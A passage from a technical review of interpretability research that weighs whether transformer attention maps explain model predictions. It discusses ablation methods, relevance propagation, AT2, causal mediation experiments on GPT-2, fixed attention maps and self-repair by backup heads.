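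The same difficulty arises inside the model, so Wang and colleagues replaced a head's output with an average instead of zeros. But an average may not be the least harmful constant, because later components can respond to it non-linearly. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) is named for the idea of choosing the best replacement instead of a conventional one.

Low agreement between attention and leave-one-out scores is therefore hard to interpret on its own. It is more convincing if it persists across several kinds of replacement and when the researcher removes groups of words.

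### Treating the attention weights as fixed

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a study of BERT, gives some indirect support to attention. It examines *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP), which passes the model's output score back through the layers to the words, dividing it at each step among the inputs according to their contributions. In a linear network, LRP gives the same result as leave-one-out.

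An attention head isn't linear, because it multiplies attention weights by value vectors and both depend on the text. One version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), CP-LRP, treats the weights as constants and passes all the relevance back through the value vectors. Another, AttnLRP, gives half the relevance to the values and half to the weights, then passes the weights' half back through the softmax to the queries and keys.

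You et al. compared CP-LRP and AttnLRP with leave-one-out on BERT classifiers for film reviews and single review sentences. CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out better. Its treatment of attention weights as constants helped most in the middle and late layers, while the AttnLRP rule could be more useful in earlier layers. AttnLRP does better on the more common tests that insert or delete words in order of importance, so which method does better can depend on the removal test used.

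They also show that the half-and-half rule depends on the order of multiplication. For example, if 2 × 3 × 4 is calculated as (2 × 3) × 4, the rule gives the three numbers scores of 6, 6 and 12. If it is calculated as 2 × (3 × 4), the scores are 12, 6 and 6. Leave-one-out gives each number a score of 24 either way, since setting any of them to zero makes the product zero. GIM corrects its gradients with the same halving that they identify as a source of error.

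The success of CP-LRP suggests that the attention weights the model used, combined with the value vectors, can be a better starting point than an unreliable gradient through the softmax. But Edin and colleagues object that treating the weights as constants may discard crucial information, such as the effect of the second "John" on the name movers' queries.

### Learning which heads to count

The strongest recent result for attention comes from Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*. Their method, AT2, predicts how removing part of a prompt will affect a model's answer. It uses only attention weights, but it learns how much to rely on each head:

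score of a passage = Σ over all heads h of θₕ × (attention from head h to the passage)

The attention term sums a head's weights on the passage's tokens and averages the sums over the answer's tokens. The coefficient θₕ is the same for every prompt. A plain average of heads is the special case in which all the coefficients are equal.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues fitted the coefficients as follows:

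1. Collect 2,000 prompts with the model's answers.
2. For each prompt, make 32 altered versions by removing every token of the source text with a probability of one half. To remove a token, block all heads from attending to it.
3. Measure the probability that the model gives to its original answer in each version.
4. Predict each result by adding up the scores of the tokens that remain, and adjust the coefficients until the predictions correlate as closely as possible with the measurements.

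This takes about 64,000 runs of the model but only has to be done once. Scoring a new prompt then requires no further removals. If the attention weights have to be recalculated, scoring takes less than half the time of a single run.

AT2 was tested on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, which answered questions from a text, and on DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, whose answers were traced back to its written reasoning. One test removed the five highest-scoring parts of the text or reasoning and measured how far the answer's log-probability fell. The other removed many random sets of parts and calculated Spearman's correlation between the predicted and actual effects.

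AT2 consistently beat both the plain average of heads and the gradient norm. It was about as accurate as a method that fits a new linear model to every prompt, which needs at least 32 extra runs per prompt to reach similar accuracy. The plain average was quite inaccurate for Phi-3.5-mini, but AT2 still worked well on that model, so the attention maps contained the information and averaging lost it. Coefficients fitted to a general set of instructions worked about as well as ones fitted to the specific task.

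Averaging attention across heads can obscure a head that attends to the relevant words. In one example, Phi-3.5-mini was answering a question about the shortest field goal that an American football player had kicked. One head attended strongly to the three distances in the text, 27, 21 and 25 yards, while two others attended to seemingly unrelated words. When all the heads were weighted equally, an apparently arbitrary token got the highest score.

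Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used AT2 to cut the less important passages from prompts in HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two passages. The models then answered better, and the improvement was larger than with the plain average or with 32 removals per prompt.

AT2 has an advantage in the main comparison because it was trained to predict the effects of removing text, which is what the tests measure. The gradient norm and the plain average had no such training. But the tests used new prompts, and AT2's fixed coefficients could not have worked there unless the attention weights on those prompts carried information about how removals would change the model's output. This is better evidence than Xu and colleagues' classifier provides, because AT2 learned from measured changes in the output.

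Like that classifier, AT2 doesn't justify reading a single attention map by eye, since finding which heads to count took tens of thousands of interventions. Cohen-Wang and colleagues did not apply AT2 to GPT-2 small, where it would need only 144 coefficients. AT2 might work less well for heads whose role depends on the text. For example, head 10.7 hurts the right answer in some prompts and helps it in others, but AT2 would have to give it the same coefficient in both.

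## Does changing the attention change the output?

A direct way to test an attention map is to change the attention while the model runs and check whether the prediction changes. Jain and Wallace did this to classifiers, using weights that no model had computed. The results on GPT-2 small are mixed. Replacing its attention weights with those from another prompt changes how it handles gender stereotypes, but makes no consistent difference to whether it picks a singular or plural verb. Removing the three name mover heads barely hurts its choice between "Mary" and "John". These experiments change different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to.

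### Three ways to intervene on a head

- *Editing the weights* gives a head different attention weights but leaves it the value vectors of the actual text.
- *Fixing the map* replaces the head's weights with constant ones, usually its average over many texts, so that they no longer depend on the words.
- *Removing the output* discards the weights and the values together.

The results can differ widely, as in this invented example. Suppose a name mover puts 0.6 of its attention weight on "Mary", 0.1 on the first "John" and the rest on words that contribute nothing. Full weight on "Mary" would add 5 to the logit difference and full weight on "John" would subtract 5, so the head contributes 0.6 × 5 − 0.1 × 5 = 2.5. Another head puts 0.9 of its weight on the previous word in every text and contributes 0.9 × 5 = 4.5.

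| Intervention | Name mover | Previous-word head |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Weights from the sentence with the first two names swapped | −2.5 | 4.5 |
| Average map over both orders of the names | 0 | 4.5 |
| Output set to zero | 0 | 0 |

Both heads affect the output, and both attention maps correctly show which words the heads take information from. But the previous-word head has the same map for every sentence, so replacing its weights with those from another sentence, or with an average across sentences, doesn't change the output.

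Editing an attention map tests whether the difference between the original and edited maps affects the model's output. A large change in the output supports the usual claim that the model gave one answer rather than another because of where the head attended. Using the same map for every text tests whether the head's attention needs to vary with the text. Removing the head's output shows whether the model depends on what the head writes, but it is weak evidence about the map because it removes the values too.

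The result of an edit also depends on where the new weights come from. Wiegreffe and Pinter objected to adversarial weights because the model might never produce them. Weights that the model computes on a similar prompt largely avoid this objection, although the model would still not normally combine them with the value vectors from the original prompt.

### Borrowed attention and gender stereotypes

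Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, made this kind of edit to GPT-2. They used prompts such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". If the model takes "she" to be the nurse, "was caring" is a likely continuation. If it takes "she" to be the farmer, "was screaming" is more likely. They measured the model's leaning with a ratio:

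y = p("was screaming") / p("was caring")

Changing "she" to "he" should raise y in a model that associates nurses with women and farmers with men. Part of the rise could come from attention, because "he" may attend to different words than "she" does. The rest could come from the pronoun itself, since a model might find "he was caring" less likely whoever "he" is. To separate the two, Vig and colleagues compared three changes with the original prompt:

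- total effect = y("he") / y("she") − 1
- indirect effect = y("she", with attention weights from "he") / y("she") − 1
- direct effect = y("he", with attention weights from "she") / y("she") − 1

They transferred only the weights with which the pronoun attends to the rest of the sentence. For example, if y were 0.50 for the original prompt, 0.65 with "he", 0.60 with only the weights changed and 0.55 with only the word changed, the total effect would be 0.30, the indirect effect 0.20 and the direct effect 0.10. The indirect and direct effects need not add up to the total in a non-linear model, as they do in this example, but they roughly did in GPT-2.

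When Vig and colleagues replaced the attention weights of all heads at once with other weights from the model itself, the indirect effect was larger than the direct effect in GPT-2 small and the three larger versions. So most of the pronoun's effect went through the attention weights. This is good evidence that attention weights can change GPT-2's output.

A few heads, mostly in the middle layers, accounted for much of the effect. In GPT-2 small, changing ten heads had as large an effect as changing all 144, and the first six heads the search selected were in layers 4 and 5. Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect, so some of what they did cancelled out.

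Head 5.10, one of the three heads with the largest effects, attends from the pronoun to the person who fits the stereotype. A year earlier, Vig had guessed from its attention map alone that this head matched pronouns to people, and the experiment supported his guess. The maps of the other two heads would have been harder to interpret, because head 5.8 attends to the words after the person who fits the stereotype and head 4.6 attends to the other person.

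The effect was modest. On Winobias, the larger of the two sets of prompts, the average total effect in GPT-2 small was 0.249, so changing the pronoun raised y by about a quarter. Vig and colleagues calculated this average after dropping every prompt with a negative total effect and the weakest quarter of those with a positive one, which left 87 of 160. Without the filter, the average was 0.115 on Winobias and 0.020 on Winogender, the other set. The filter makes sense for studying how the model produces a bias where it has one, but the results don't show how GPT-2 small treats pronouns in general.

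### Borrowed attention and verb agreement

Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues applied the same method to grammar in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021). A prompt such as "The kids gently" should continue with "admire", not "admires". They changed the subject from plural to singular, or the reverse, and measured how much this changed the ratio of the wrong verb form's probability to the right one's. They used six sentence structures, with 300 prompts for each.

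Changing the subject had a very large total effect, between 1,000 and 5,000 where the verb comes straight after its subject, depending on the size of GPT-2. But when Finlayson and colleagues transferred attention in GPT-2 small one head at a time, they found no consistent pattern. Positive and negative effects were about equally common for most structures, and their sum was close to zero. Head 11.11 had the most consistently positive effects, but they were usually small. Finlayson and colleagues say the effects may be noise.

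The experiment could hardly have detected what the heads do here, so its result isn't strong evidence against attention maps. (This assumes that Finlayson and colleagues, whose appendix isn't explicit on the point, transferred the weights as Vig and colleagues did.) Suppose a head at "gently" puts 0.9 of its weight on the subject, whether that is "kid" or "kids". The subject's value vector contributes +1 to the plural verb for "kids" and −1 for "kid". The head then contributes 0.9 or −0.9, which could decide the verb. But its weights are the same in both cases, so transferring them changes nothing. In the pronoun experiment, transferring the weights could change the output because "she" and "he" could attend to different people.

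In prompts like "The kids gently", attention must be involved, because the model predicts the verb from its state at "gently", and only attention heads can move the information that "kids" is plural to that position. In "The athlete", the model predicts the verb from the subject's own position, so it doesn't need attention to get the subject's number. If changing the attention has no effect on the verb in "The athlete", this may be because the model didn't need attention there, but that can't explain a lack of effect in "The kids gently".

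Finlayson and colleagues then set each head to zero instead, and the results were more consistent. Head 0.10 mattered in every structure. It always attends to the second word of the prompt. The researchers suggest that lower layers contribute to agreement largely through the positions of important words rather than through grammar. The prompts can't fully separate these explanations, since the second word is usually the subject. For most structures, heads in the top layers also had positive effects when set to zero, although no single head stood out.

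So removing heads revealed some that swapping the subject's number had missed. That fits with the values carrying the number, but doesn't prove it, because setting a head to zero can also hurt the prediction by removing a constant that later layers rely on.

### Pushing all heads towards function words

Sagar Dangal and Manoj Shakya tried a much blunter edit in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*. They suspected that articles, prepositions and punctuation marks help models keep track of earlier text. If attention to these words is what helps, they reasoned, more of it should help more. So they raised the scores of these words before the softmax:

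A′(i, j) = softmax(qᵢ · kⱼ / √dₖ + B(j))

B(j) is a constant δ if the token at position j is a function word or punctuation mark, and 0 otherwise. The experiments used values of δ up to 2, each applied to every head in every layer.

Dangal and Shakya found no significant improvement in GPT-2 or in LLaMA-3.2-1B. In OPT-1.3B, small gains at short distances offset small losses at longer ones. They conclude that attention mostly reflects what the model does and doesn't control it.

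The evidence that changing GPT-2's attention changes its output is weak, because Dangal and Shakya don't establish that their intervention changed GPT-2's attention. They report that attention to function words rose by 16% to 24%, but they give values only for OPT-1.3B (from 0.0113 to 0.0131) and LLaMA-3.2-1B (from 0.0112 to 0.0139). Those values cover only words five tokens back. They acknowledge that they didn't check longer distances, where an attention sink might have absorbed the change.

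The rise is also surprisingly small. If function words hold a share F of a head's attention, the bias multiplies the weight of each one by

e^δ / (1 − F + F e^δ)

With δ = 2, a head that gives function words 30% of its attention would multiply their weights by about 2.5. The multiplier would be as low as 1.2 only if function words already had about 80% of the attention. The reported averages may instead include other words. The starting value for OPT-1.3B, 0.0113, matches the paper's average for all tokens at that distance.

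A further problem is what the experiment measured. The paper reports the results as changes in "degradation", in percentage points. Its only formula for degradation is the fall in attention with distance:

degradation at distance d = (1 − attention at d / attention at 5) × 100%

If Dangal and Shakya used this measure here too, they compared attention with attention, and the result is not evidence about GPT-2's predictions. They may instead have used a measure based on predictions, as they did in other experiments, but they don't define the measure in their description of this experiment.

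Even with better measurements, changing the attention of all the heads at once wouldn't test any one head's attention map. In the sentence about Mary and John, the change would draw attention towards "the", "a", "to" and the comma. The name movers would read less from "Mary", which should lower the score for "Mary", but so would the negative name movers, which should raise it. The logit difference might therefore stay about the same even though the effects of both groups depend on where they attend.

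Dangal and Shakya also checked whether models whose attention falls off faster with distance are worse at retrieving facts. They asked each model to rank the right name above three distractors. GPT-2 managed this in at most 17% of trials, below the 25% expected from guessing, so the test can't show much about GPT-2. The two larger models scored almost the same at a distance of 10 tokens, but at 80 tokens OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84% of trials and LLaMA-3.2-1B in only 58.5%. LLaMA's attention also declined faster, so its lower score is what one would expect if attention mattered, not the opposite, as Dangal and Shakya say. Two models are too few to establish the relationship either way.

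### Replacing maps with fixed ones

If a model works equally well when a head's attention map is the same for every text, the map can't explain why the model treated one text differently from another. *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* (Hassid, Peng and colleagues, 2022) tested this on BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa by averaging each head's map over a set of texts and using that average for every new input. The heads still moved information between positions, and the value vectors still depended on the text.

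The models' own parameters stayed frozen, and only a small classifier on top was trained for each of six tasks. Replacing every attention map lowered performance by an average of only 8% relative to the unmodified models. Replacing half of them made little or no difference in most cases, if a learned score chose which half. Models that originally performed better tended to lose more.

The 8% figure understates how much attention matters, because some of these tasks hardly need it. Hassid and colleagues also tried replacing the maps with zeros, which in effect removes all the heads. The table shows their results for the smaller version of RoBERTa. The last column, calculated from their rounded scores, is the share of the heads' benefit that remains with average maps.

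| Task | Normal attention | Average maps | No heads | Benefit kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence acceptable English? (CoLA) | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 58% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 25% |
| Is the review positive? (SST-2) | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 64% |
| Which words are names? | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 91% |
| What part of speech is each word? | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 100% |

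Fixed attention maps are nearly enough for finding names, perhaps because the neighbouring words usually identify them. They keep only about a quarter of the benefit of attention for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The CoLA score falls by a third, although the paper reports that no drop exceeded 20%.

Performance fell much more on predicting missing words, which was these models' training task and is the closest of the tasks to what GPT-2 does. With all maps fixed, the logarithm of perplexity rose by 1 to 1.5, which makes perplexity roughly 2.7 to 4.5 times as high if these are natural logarithms. Hassid and colleagues suggest that the drop was larger because the models had specialised in this task during training and so adapted to the change less easily, not because the task needs more attention. As evidence, they show that the logarithm rose by only 0.44 for ELECTRA,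 a similar model with a different training task. But ELECTRA was much worse at predicting missing words to begin with, so its performance may have had less room to fall.

Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, studied a model much closer to GPT-2 small. They wanted to reduce the computation needed for training by no longer computing attention weights that hardly vary. They trained a model with GPT-2 small's dimensions (12 layers, 12 heads per layer and 124 million parameters) from scratch on educational web pages. Halfway through training, they ranked the heads by how much their attention maps varied between texts, fixed the maps that varied least, and continued training.

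The fixed weights depend only on position:

P(i, j) = exp(α(j) + ρ(i − j)) / Z(i)

Here α(j) is a preference for position j, which can represent an attention sink, ρ(i − j) is a preference for distance i − j, and Z(i) makes the weights add up to 1. Li and colleagues chose these preferences to match each head's average map. The table gives the increase in perplexity over ordinary attention.

| Model | When the maps became fixed | Heads fixed | Rise in perplexity |
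|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | Halfway through training | 25% | 0.77% |
| 124 million parameters | Halfway through training | 50% | 2.49% |
| 124 million parameters | After training | 25% | 8.17% |
| 1 billion parameters | Halfway through training | 25% | 0.51% |
| 1 billion parameters | Halfway through training | 50% | 2.03% |

The small losses in the midway experiments show that a model can learn to do without many text-dependent maps, but not that a finished model wasn't using them. The third row is the better comparison for GPT-2 small, whose training is over. In that row, fixing the quarter of heads chosen for their low variation raised perplexity by about 8%. That is still a small loss for 36 heads, but more than ten times the loss when the model had time to adapt.

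Some of the midway results also show how much later training can compensate for changes to the heads. When Li and colleagues removed the low-variation half of the heads and continued training, perplexity rose by 3.0%, compared with 2.5% when they fixed those heads' maps instead. Fixing the maps of a random half of the heads raised it by 3.6%. So it matters which heads have fixed maps, although the differences are modest.

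They also fixed heads in Qwen3-4B, a much larger model that was already trained, without training it further. With 10% of the heads fixed, average accuracy on five tasks fell by 0.37 percentage points, and it fell further when they fixed more heads.

Neither study used GPT-2 small's weights, but Vig and Belinkov's variability scores suggest which of its heads could work with a fixed attention map. Head 4.11, which attends to the previous token regardless of the words, would be an obvious candidate. Its map describes the head well but is nearly the same for every text, so it can't by itself explain why two texts led to different predictions.

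The name movers are the opposite case. The right name comes first in some of Wang and colleagues' sentences and second in others. Averaging the heads' attention over both orders would give the two names similar weight, so the heads would no longer favour the right one. Their attention maps are informative because they depend on the text. An average result for a whole model doesn't show which kind of head someone is looking at.

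### Backup name movers

Removing a head can also have little effect because other heads take over. In the 2022 preprint of their study, Wang and colleagues switched off all three name movers, the heads with the largest direct effect in favour of the right name. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%, or about 0.18.

After turning off the name movers, the researchers searched again for heads that directly affect the logits, and called the eight strongest "backup name movers". Before the removal, four of the eight already behaved much like name movers. Of the other four, two attended equally to "Mary" and "John" and copied both, one favoured the first "John", and one seemed to copy the subject of the clause, the second "John".

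The 5% figure seems to apply to the whole model. In the circuit on its own, removing the name movers reduced the logit difference by roughly a fifth to a third. Perhaps heads outside the circuit also help make up the loss when they are available.

Some of the recovery may not require any backup heads. McDougall and colleagues found that the negative name movers suppress "Mary" in response to how strongly the name movers favour it. Removing the name movers therefore removes much of the model's support for "Mary" but also some of the suppression, which offsets part of the loss.

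Wang and colleagues suspect that self-repair comes from *dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it learns not to depend on any one of them, but later work makes dropout less likely to be the full explanation. Tom McGrath and colleagues reported in 2023 that when they removed one attention layer from a language model, another layer compensated, even in models trained without dropout. In 2024, Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda found self-repair after removing single heads in several families of models on ordinary text. The repair was usually incomplete, but it varied a lot between prompts and sometimes overshot the original effect. They traced part of it to the final layer normalisation, whose scale changes when a head's output is removed.

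Because of self-repair, a small effect from removing a head is poor evidence that its attention map was misleading. The name movers raise the logit of "Mary" in the normal run, even though other heads would raise it if the name movers were removed.

Path patching largely avoids the problem because it holds the other heads at their normal outputs, so no backup head can respond. It measures what these heads contributed on a given run, which is closer to what people want from an explanation than how the model would perform without them.

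Researchers can also check for backup heads by comparing single changes with joint ones, since redundant heads have a joint effect much larger than the sum of their single effects. In Vig and colleagues' pronoun experiment, the joint effect and the sum were within about 11% of each other in every version of GPT-2, which suggests that the heads weren't compensating for one another much. Finlayson and colleagues changed heads only one at a time and recommend testing groups in future work. Until someone does, backup heads are another possible reason they found so little.
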